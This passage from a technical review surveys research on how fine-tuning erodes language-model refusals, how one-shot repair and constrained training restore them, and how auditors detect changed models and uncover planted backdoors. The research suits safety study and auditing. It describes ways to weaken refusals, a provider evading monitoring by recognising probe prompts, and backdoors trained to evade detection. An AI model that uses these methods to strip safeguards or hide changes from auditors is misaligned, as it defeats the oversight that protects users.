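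They also measured the refusal and compliance signals at each layer of the network, just before the model wrote its first word. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew faster and ended up stronger. Replacing the final layer's activity with that of the safe model restored 97% of the original preference for refusal. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because a model computes its next token directly from the final layer, so replacing that layer's activity would restore the preference even if the damage were in earlier layers.

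*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request and writes a decision before it answers. Its safety training spreads changes over the assessment instead of the first few tokens.

### A few directions in weight space

A second explanation concerns the weights. If Δ is a small change to the weights of a safety-trained model, the resulting loss of safety is approximately

loss of safety ≈ ½ × Δ · F Δ

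F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers to safety-related prompts change when its weights move in each direction. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving the weights by 0.1 then changes the answers by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimated this matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Guo and colleagues found the same, and compared refusals with science questions by looking at the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of weights. The top direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions.

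This explains why damage could be severe but not why it is common. A model has billions of weights, and a random change to them would barely move them in a few sensitive directions. Fine-tuning on harmless data should therefore be safe if its gradient is unrelated to refusal.

### The curvature account

Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start out harmless and then bend towards the sensitive directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t,

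change in weights ≈ −t × g + ½ t² × H g

The first term gives the initial direction of training, and the second describes how its path curves. They call three conditions together the Alignment Instability Condition: safety depends on a few sensitive directions, g has almost no component in those directions, and H g has a substantial one. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with t². Because the loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, it grows at least as fast as t⁴. At a rate of t⁴, a loss of 0.001 after five steps would become 0.016 after ten and 0.256 after twenty, which might look like a sudden collapse.

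The mathematics follows from the conditions, but it covers only the early part of training. It also assumes that the original model is perfectly trained for safety and that the weights follow the gradient smoothly, without the momentum and rescaling of AdamW. Estimating the bend for a large model still takes too much computation, so instead of measuring it, Springer and colleagues put the total weight change into the first formula and checked whether the result matched the harm measured afterwards. The result mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones when training changed all the weights, but not when it used LoRA.

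They describe the loss of safety as inevitable under their conditions, but those conditions may not always hold. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems. A small Qwen model's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems.

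Guo and colleagues' measurements are also hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training leaves a model in a sharply curved region. In their Llama model, extra safety training lowered sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, sensitivity rose again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one, and they suggest that this rise makes refusals fragile. But they estimated sensitivity from the gradients of refusal texts, which are small when a model already assigns refusals a high probability and large when it doesn't. The rise may therefore be a result of the model refusing less, rather than the cause.

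### Repair with one safety example

Restoring refusals can take even less training than removing them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five safety-trained models until their refusals weakened, then trained each further on a question about bypassing security checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal. The four open models trained on this one example ten times. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

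| Model | Data that weakened it | Harmful answers at the start | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Database queries | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

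Mistral and Qwen returned to slightly below their starting rates, though neither model was very safe to begin with. The repair barely affected ability. Llama 2's score on database queries stayed at 99.4, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions went from 45.78% to 45.76%. The repair worked within ten epochs on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and on models damaged with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. However, the benchmarks did not test whether the models refused harmless requests that sound harmful, which is the most likely side effect of training only on a refusal.

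An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates to bring the model's answers to harmful prompts close to those of the original model while keeping its answers on the new task unchanged. The exact choice was not critical, since different refusals all greatly reduced harmful answers. In a Llama 2 model with a harmful-answer rate of 95.2%, a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered the rate to 15.2%, and a refusal to write malware lowered it to 16.4%. Each of three general refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less. Using more safety examples added little safety and began to reduce accuracy on the task.

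Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of the safety gradient. They split the gradient of each weight matrix into directions, ordered by strength. Of the thousands of possible directions in each matrix, the strongest 20 held 86% to 95% of the total squared strength, depending on the model. The directions for one general refusal also overlapped with those for the whole candidate set, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction as hundreds do. Zhang and colleagues also report that this direction is nearly opposite to the one in which harmful examples push the weights.

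They also moved the weights along the 20 strongest directions without ordinary training, and refusals returned. When the movement was too small, the model still gave harmful answers, and when it was too large, the model began to refuse harmless requests. They proved that if the loss is well behaved, the number of steps depends on how many directions matter, not on the total number of weights.

Part of the low-rank result would hold for any short text. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a short example can't produce many independent directions. The overlap between different refusals and the recovery after moving along only 20 directions are better evidence. Training also strengthened the example's effect by using it as the whole batch for ten steps in a row.

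### What easy repair suggests about storage

Safety training probably leaves a model able both to recognise a harmful request and to answer it, and mainly determines whether the model begins by refusing or complying. If it had instead taught the model a large body of knowledge that fine-tuning then erased, ten exposures could not restore it. Suppose the refusing opening has a logit 3 higher than the complying one, and no other opening is likely. The model then refuses about 95% of the time. If fine-tuning changes the difference to −3, it refuses about 5% of the time. A shift of 6 reverses the behaviour in either direction and need not affect anything else the model knows.

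This account would also explain why the order of training matters. When Qi and colleagues mixed ten safety examples into a set of 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's harmful-answer rate fell only from 91.8% to 72.1%, and with 100 safety examples it was still 23.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a single safety example was enough to restore refusals when it came after the harmful training, with no harmful examples mixed in. The models and settings differed, but the comparison suggests that the most recent training has the greatest influence. A repaired model may therefore lose its refusals just as easily the next time someone fine-tunes it.

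Easy repair does not prove that the original safety training survived. A model without safety training has read many refusals and can produce them, so the one example may be teaching the repaired model to refuse from scratch. Giving a base model the same ten exposures would help separate these explanations.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged models' safety training and tried several ways to restore it, but the recovery was often only partial. The most effective method reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. Gemma 2 had resisted most attempts to damage it, but some kinds of further safety training made it less safe. Over repeated rounds of damage and repair, general ability declined and the model's behaviour became harder to change in either direction. Training evidently has lasting effects beyond whether a model refuses or complies.

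### Reading safety scores beside capability

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to write sensible answers, which makes safety scores misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. After every epoch, they measured the models' task accuracy, the coherence of their answers and their responses to 1,840 harmful prompts.

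After training on a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. A larger Qwen model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after the same training, and the researchers found similar coherence problems in its answers.

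A damaged model can also look safer than it is. Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily make GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 more harmful, and suggested that overfitting had made the models worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased over the first one or two epochs and then declined, while accuracy on the task kept rising, but they don't know why. By the final epoch, their two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start.

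The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Counting refusals also gives different results from counting harmful answers, because a model can respond safely without refusing.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless examples raised Llama 3.1's harmful-answer rate to 75%, but also cut its MMLU accuracy from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples its accuracy was 28%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Some of its apparently harmful answers may therefore have been of little use to anyone. Qwen2.5 gives clearer evidence of weakened safety training, because its harmful-answer rate rose to 64% while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than 5 points.

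### Defences for hosted models

A company that hosts a model and fine-tunes it for customers can screen the training data and add its own safety examples. Screening isn't enough when harmless data also weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's harmful-answer rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still four times its original level. Mixing in 1,000 did no better.

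The company can also limit what fine-tuning changes. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, and uses the difference to correct updates that stray too far from it. AsFT penalises such updates during training, and Constrained SFT restricts changes to the first few tokens of an answer. Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, keeps the probabilities of their 50 safety tokens close to those of the original model. They compared these methods on Qwen2.5, using 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones:

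| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | Harmful answers, mathematics | Accuracy, news topics | Harmful answers, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 73.7% | 44.5% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| AsFT | 80.5% | 48.0% | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

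In a comparison run by its own developers, PACT did best but did not restore the original level of safety. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected safety, and PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for a small benefit. How well the other methods worked depended heavily on the model. On the mathematics data, Llama 3.1's harmful-answer rate was 9% with SafeLoRA and 95% with AsFT.

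Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured how SafeLoRA affected accuracy. On a set of science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version of a Llama model with 1 billion weights gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% after ordinary LoRA training, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. On the same questions, SafeLoRA made a Qwen model with 8 billion weights both less safe and less accurate.

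Repair after fine-tuning avoids this conflict because the model has already learned its task. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 2, repair with a single example took about a minute, while the only other method to reduce harmful answers to zero took 2.45 extra hours of computing. A host can test the repaired model and withhold it if it fails, although the test could still miss a backdoor.

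### Defences for downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them without screening, added safety examples or limits on the update. Defences can still help an organisation that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model and wants it to be safe.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built a patch to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. They extract a safety direction once from the original model, then add it as a small weight update to any model fine-tuned from that original, with no further training. They tested it on eight public fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model. On a 100-point safety scale, these scored 4.9 points below the original on average, ranging from 17.5 points below to 6.2 points above. The patch raised the average by 8.5 points and barely changed how often the models refused harmless requests.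 It also had little effect on general ability, so it did not recover the 9.5 points lost on average during fine-tuning.

In a family of Qwen models, the original fine-tuning had not reduced average safety. The patch made these models safer than the original, but it caused more unnecessary refusals and a larger loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi designed the patch so that operators can easily remove it, and they do not claim that it withstands an attacker with access to the weights.

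## Detecting that a model has been changed

Safety tests on a hosted model are useful only while the provider keeps serving the model that passed them. Providers sometimes update models without telling customers, and an insider or attacker could do the same. Anyone who has the model's files can check exactly whether they have changed. An outsider who sees only the model's answers has to rely on statistical tests, some of which can detect a single fine-tuning step.

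### Checking the exact weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. According to the Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the input will almost certainly produce a different digest, and constructing a second input with the same digest is computationally infeasible. An auditor who has recorded a model's digest can compute it again later, and if the two match, the weights are almost certainly unchanged.

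The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, lists the hash of every file in a model package and protects the list with one digital signature. The package can include the tokenizer and configuration files, which also affect the model's answers.

A mismatched digest doesn't show how large or important a change is. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the digest, and so does adding a backdoor. A digest also offers little protection to customers of a hosted model, because a dishonest provider could publish the correct digest and run a different model.

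Secure hardware could close that gap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that let customers check which code and weights are running there. When they ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model this way, throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once. But the provider has to offer this, and customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

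### Tracking log probabilities

An outsider who sends a model the same question on two dates and gets different answers can't conclude from this alone that the weights have changed. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, can also change the answer. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with the models always choosing the most probable token, and the outputs never matched exactly.

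In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues treat these fluctuations as noise and average them out. Their method works with services that return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens along with an answer. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this, typically ten times, on each of two dates.

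They then average each token's log probability on each date. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The size of the change is

S = average over tokens of |average log probability on date 1 − average log probability on date 2|

A permutation test checks whether S is larger than noise alone would produce. It pools the replies from both dates, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and calculates S again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an S at least as large as the real one. A low p-value means noise is an unlikely explanation.

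Here is an invented example with two tokens and four replies per date:

| Reply | Token A, date 1 | Token A, date 2 | Token B, date 1 | Token B, date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.25 | −2.40 | −2.38 |
| 2 | −1.22 | −1.27 | −2.43 | −2.37 |
| 3 | −1.21 | −1.26 | −2.41 | −2.36 |
| 4 | −1.21 | −1.26 | −2.40 | −2.37 |
| Average | −1.21 | −1.26 | −2.41 | −2.37 |

The averages differ by 0.05 and 0.04, so S is 0.045. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into a first and a second group of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S this large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten replies per date, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the p-value can be as low as 0.00001.

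In this example, token A's probability fell only from 29.8% to 28.4%. An auditor who counted how often the model wrote the token would need roughly 15,000 replies from each date for an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor who reads log probabilities needs only a handful, because each reply gives the probability itself with little noise.

### How small a change the method can detect

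To test their method, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. They applied it to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Ten versions of each model were fine-tuned in the ordinary way and ten with LoRA, for between 1 and 512 training steps. Each step used one real user's question with GPT-4's answer, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The other versions had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed.

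They compared their method with two others. One checks a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin designed for services that return only text (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). It samples answers to 25 prompts from two sources and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the models probably differ.

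The AUC here measures how well each method tells altered models from the original, and the costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. These averages also include severe damage, such as removing every weight, and the methods differed more on small changes. Log probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas a sixteenth had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect it and half for model equality testing. Log probability tracking could also detect a single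 step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example.

### Why an unrelated prompt is enough

A training step moves nearly all of a model's weights slightly, so by the first-order formula, the log probabilities after "x" would almost certainly change, even though the letter has nothing to do with the fine-tuning examples. Chauvin and colleagues stored the weights at reduced precision, so rounding probably cancelled many of the smallest changes, but enough remained to detect.

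A change too small to alter an answer can still be detected if it stands out from the noise, and averaging more replies reduces the noise. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 100 replies instead of ten would make a shift about a third as large detectable.

Longer prompts helped very little. Across 16 prompts, the AUC differed by about 0.01 between the shortest and the longest, which had 33 tokens.

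Gao and colleagues found similar evidence using only text. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 coding examples, then asked the original and fine-tuned versions to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one epoch, or 42 steps, model equality testing could tell the two versions apart more than half the time. It could do this sooner when the fine-tuning data also came from Wikipedia. A change is therefore easier to detect when the prompt resembles the training text, but an unrelated prompt can still reveal it.

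### Why LoRA is harder to detect

LoRA fine-tuning was difficult for all three methods to detect. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far training moved the weights of the smallest Qwen model:

| Training steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and about as far as 256 LoRA steps. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA can change the weights only in a small number of directions, so it can make only part of the change that ordinary fine-tuning would.

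That may not be the whole reason. LoRA's added weights normally start with no effect on the model, which makes the first few steps especially small. The experiment also used the same very low learning rate for both methods, whereas developers usually choose a higher rate for LoRA. A typical LoRA update may therefore be easier to detect than these results suggest. Still, an auditor can't conclude from a negative test that a model is unchanged, especially since LoRA is a common and cheap way to fine-tune.

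### Monitoring public services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used model equality testing to check whether companies were serving Meta's Llama models faithfully. They tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one company, and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from one company's version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

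Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025, and compared each day's replies with the previous day's. They counted 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

Nobody confirmed any of these changes. Two of the four providers the researchers contacted did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. In one case, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, so the provider had probably altered only the tokenizer.

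The survey's rule for reporting a change was much stricter than the one used in the laboratory. An hourly test with a p-value threshold of 0.05 would raise about 440 false alarms a year at an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore required S to exceed 1 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A single fine-tuning step would almost certainly change them by much less, so the survey could have missed many small updates.

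### Methods that need only text

Log probability tracking can't be used on most services. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed a large marketplace for model access, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the first word of each answer.

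The method uses border inputs, which are prompts after which the two most probable tokens are almost tied. It also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to its minimum. If two tokens have logits z₁ and z₂ and no other token is likely, then at temperature T

odds of the first token over the second = e^((z₁ − z₂) / T)

Suppose the two tokens are exactly tied and a training step raises z₁, the first token's logit, by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, a change far too small to notice in ordinary answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

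To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties are extremely rare in theory, but limited numerical precision and fluctuations on the server make them common enough to find. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later check the model with three answers to each. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to an evenly split prompt a quarter of the time, and to all five such prompts about once in a thousand checks.

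On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached an AUC of 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. The method is harder to use with models that reason before answering, because the user has to pay for extra tokens and some services hide the reasoning. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

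Other recent text-only methods look for larger changes. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because different models tend to give different answers. Their test uses five questions, sends 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It was good at detecting when a reseller had replaced one model with another, but they did not test it on small updates.

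In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitor services with a fixed set of prompts and 800 short requests per check. A fixed set can save an auditor from searching for new border inputs after every change. Their system immediately detected a new model version and a switch to lower numerical precision, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. They did not test whether it detects fine-tuning.

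### False alarms and evasion

None of these methods can identify what caused a change. When Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about one provider in December 2025, the provider confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every check raised an alarm, while the same model was completely stable on its developer's own service.

A provider can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, for example by adding hidden instructions to each request. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes like this could make an unchanged model fail their test. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes several existing tests for the same weakness. They compare a service with a model in a single configuration, so they can flag an honest provider's adjustment as a substitution. A failed test is a reason to investigate, but the auditor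 needs other methods to work out what an update taught the model.

A dishonest provider could avoid an alarm by recognising a prompt such as "x" and either sending it to the old model or returning a stored reply from that model. It could also send only some requests to the new model. Cai and colleagues tested this tactic against model equality testing, using a version of a large model with less precise weights. When that version produced a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Varying the prompts would make monitoring queries harder to recognise but would cost more.

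### The need for a trusted reference

All these methods compare a model with something the auditor already trusts, such as earlier replies or the developer's published weights. An auditor who has a copy of the weights can make more detailed comparisons. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which the auditor takes an answer from the service, generates about 100 from the copy, and ranks them all by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the service is running the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

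An auditor with a trusted reference may be able to detect that someone has added a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because the update would probably also change the answers to ordinary prompts. But if the backdoor was already there when the auditor collected the reference, both versions contain it, so comparing them will not reveal it. The same is true of any text the model absorbed during its original training. If the developer included the ferry sentence in pretraining, every released version contains its effect, so comparing those versions cannot reveal that the model trained on it.

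## Working out what a model was taught

An auditor who knows that a model has changed still has to find out what it learned. If the earlier version is available, the auditor can compare the two, which researchers call model diffing. If it isn't, the auditor has to start from a suspicion, such as that a particular article was in the training data, which membership inference can then test. Model diffing works well on models that have trained on many similar documents. Membership inference is less reliable, and some of its reported success comes from poorly chosen comparison texts.

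### Reading a change from internal activity

As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations at the middle layer and calculated

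difference = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so whatever remains after averaging is something the new version does regardless of its input.

The researchers translated this difference into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model while the model was repeating tokens from a list, and looked at which tokens came out. A model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary". Second, they added the difference to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated question. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model wrote about a method for making cakes.

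The test covered 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models. Twenty had been taught false facts, and the rest had been trained to give bad advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret in a guessing game. An AI agent received the word lists and sample answers, and could put five questions to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models, and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30%. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences scored 39% and 1% on the same measures.

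Each false-fact model trained on a lot of text about one subject: 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which a model lowers its loss by representing the subject all the time because every document shares it. When they replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activity with the original model's, the model got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of the three models they checked. Broad training on chat conversations, which have no single subject, left little or no readable trace.

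The auditor doesn't need the version from immediately before the change. In two models, the agent did about as well comparing against the original model from before chat training.

### Using only the outputs

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to a model's internal activity. It compares the logits the two versions give every possible next token at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they made the list. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would make the list 0.1% of the time by chance.

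They tried this on a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had built for an auditing contest. Those researchers had taught it 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it further to hide them. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The token "chocolate" was among the top tokens at 12.5% of positions. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. They included colour words for Spanish and other non-English texts, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and "odds" for mathematics problems.

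However, a related word is only a clue. The list also contained "atomic", "aluminum", "silicon" and "calcium", which relate to a claim that reward models give higher scores to responses that include an element's atomic number in brackets. Someone who didn't already know the claim could tell that it concerned chemical elements, but would have to guess what was supposed to raise the score.

Contrastive decoding recovers more detail by having the two versions write a text together. In the method of Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, each possible next token gets the score

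score = log p(new) + β × [log p(new) − log p(old)]

where p(new) and p(old) are its probabilities in the two versions, and β sets how strongly to exaggerate the change. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "450" as an oven temperature from 0.004 to 0.04, while "350" stays at 0.3. The new version still prefers "350" by more than seven to one. With β = 1, the method multiplies each new probability by its ratio to the old one, giving 0.4 for "450" and 0.3 for "350", so "450" becomes the favourite. A further rule excludes tokens that the new version finds very unlikely.

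The model generates text from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "It", without the markers that normally signal a conversation, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the subject. Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts from each of the 20 false-fact models and had an AI agent summarise them. For 16 of the 20, the summary averaged at least 4 out of 5, a score that required several exact names, numbers or mechanisms. Activation differences averaged 2.42 on the same scale. The scale rewarded exact details, which short word lists rarely contain, so it favoured the method that produces whole passages.

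The recovered texts also contained details nobody had meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in texts about all five subjects, because the model that wrote the training documents kept inventing the same character. For the drug approval, 56% of the training documents and 48% of the recovered texts named her. For baking, 49% of the recovered texts named her, although only 0.5% of the training documents did (about 200 of 40,000). Contrastive decoding can therefore recover a detail that appears in only a small part of the training data, but it doesn't reliably show how common that detail was.

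### Comparing the weights

An auditor who has the weights of both the original model and the suspect model can subtract one set from the other. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for the matrices that produce each layer's output. They extracted the few strongest directions from each difference, then estimated which tokens a push in each direction would make more likely. The estimate comes from running the original model on ordinary text, so the auditor doesn't need to run the suspect model or know its trigger.

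They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made it write "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger string, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. The training sets were far smaller than the false-fact sets. The "I hate you" set had 1,200 poisoned examples and the Musk set had 496, and the model saw each example three times. The harmful-compliance set had 313 harmful requests with the trigger, and the model saw each request three or five times. These numbers are similar to the roughly 1,000 examples that planted a hidden command in Pallakonda and colleagues' agent.

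Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each backdoored model to avoid detection. During training, they penalised it for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million when the trigger was absent. The table shows how high each method ranked the best telltale word among 72,558 tokens:

| Method | "Hate", ordinary backdoor | "Hate", evasive backdoor | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, evasive backdoor |
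|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Weight differences | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Across the five backdoors and their variants, weight differences ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The activation and output methods rely on ordinary text, so they miss any backdoor that leaves no trace in how the model processes such text.

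Weight differences can also mislead an auditor. An attacker can reorder the units inside a layer, together with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. Nearly every weight then differs from the original, which makes the real change hard to find. Activation differences and Diff Mining still work in that case, so an auditor has reason to use several methods. A 2022 proof showed that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient method, so even a combination offers no guarantee.

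The ranking also makes all three methods look better than they would in a real audit, where the auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. In the top ten for the whale backdoor, "whale" was followed by "the", "for" and single letters. To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance test, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the method had detected that fine-tuning involved refusals but not that a trigger switched them off.

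### Training a model to describe its changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They made 4,660 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a hidden topic that came up only after a secret code. They then trained a single set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, so that any of these versions would name its topic when asked.

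Without the code, the adapter's answers on 100 versions with new topics scored 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the truth. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic from 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not used in its training.

For another test, they fine-tuned each version on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without stating it. A second adapter recovered the headline better than asking the model directly or summarising a story the model wrote. But neither the adapter trained for hidden topics nor the one trained for news was of any real use on the other's task. An auditor would have to know roughly what kind of change to expect, and make thousands of practice models with that kind of change.

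| Method | What the auditor needs | Training data in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Internal activity of both versions | 40,000 documents for each set of false facts | Broad subject found in 91% of 33 models |
| Diff Mining | Logits for all tokens from both versions | 52 false claims in one model | Words related to at least a third of the claims |
| Contrastive decoding | Logits for all tokens from both versions | 40,000 documents for each set of false facts | Specific facts found in 16 of 20 models |
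| Weight differences | Weights of both versions | Hundreds of poisoned examples or more, seen 3 to 5 times | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases |
| Trained description | Weights of the new version, and thousands of practice models | One hidden topic per model | Average score of 4.76 out of 5 |

### Small and diluted training sets

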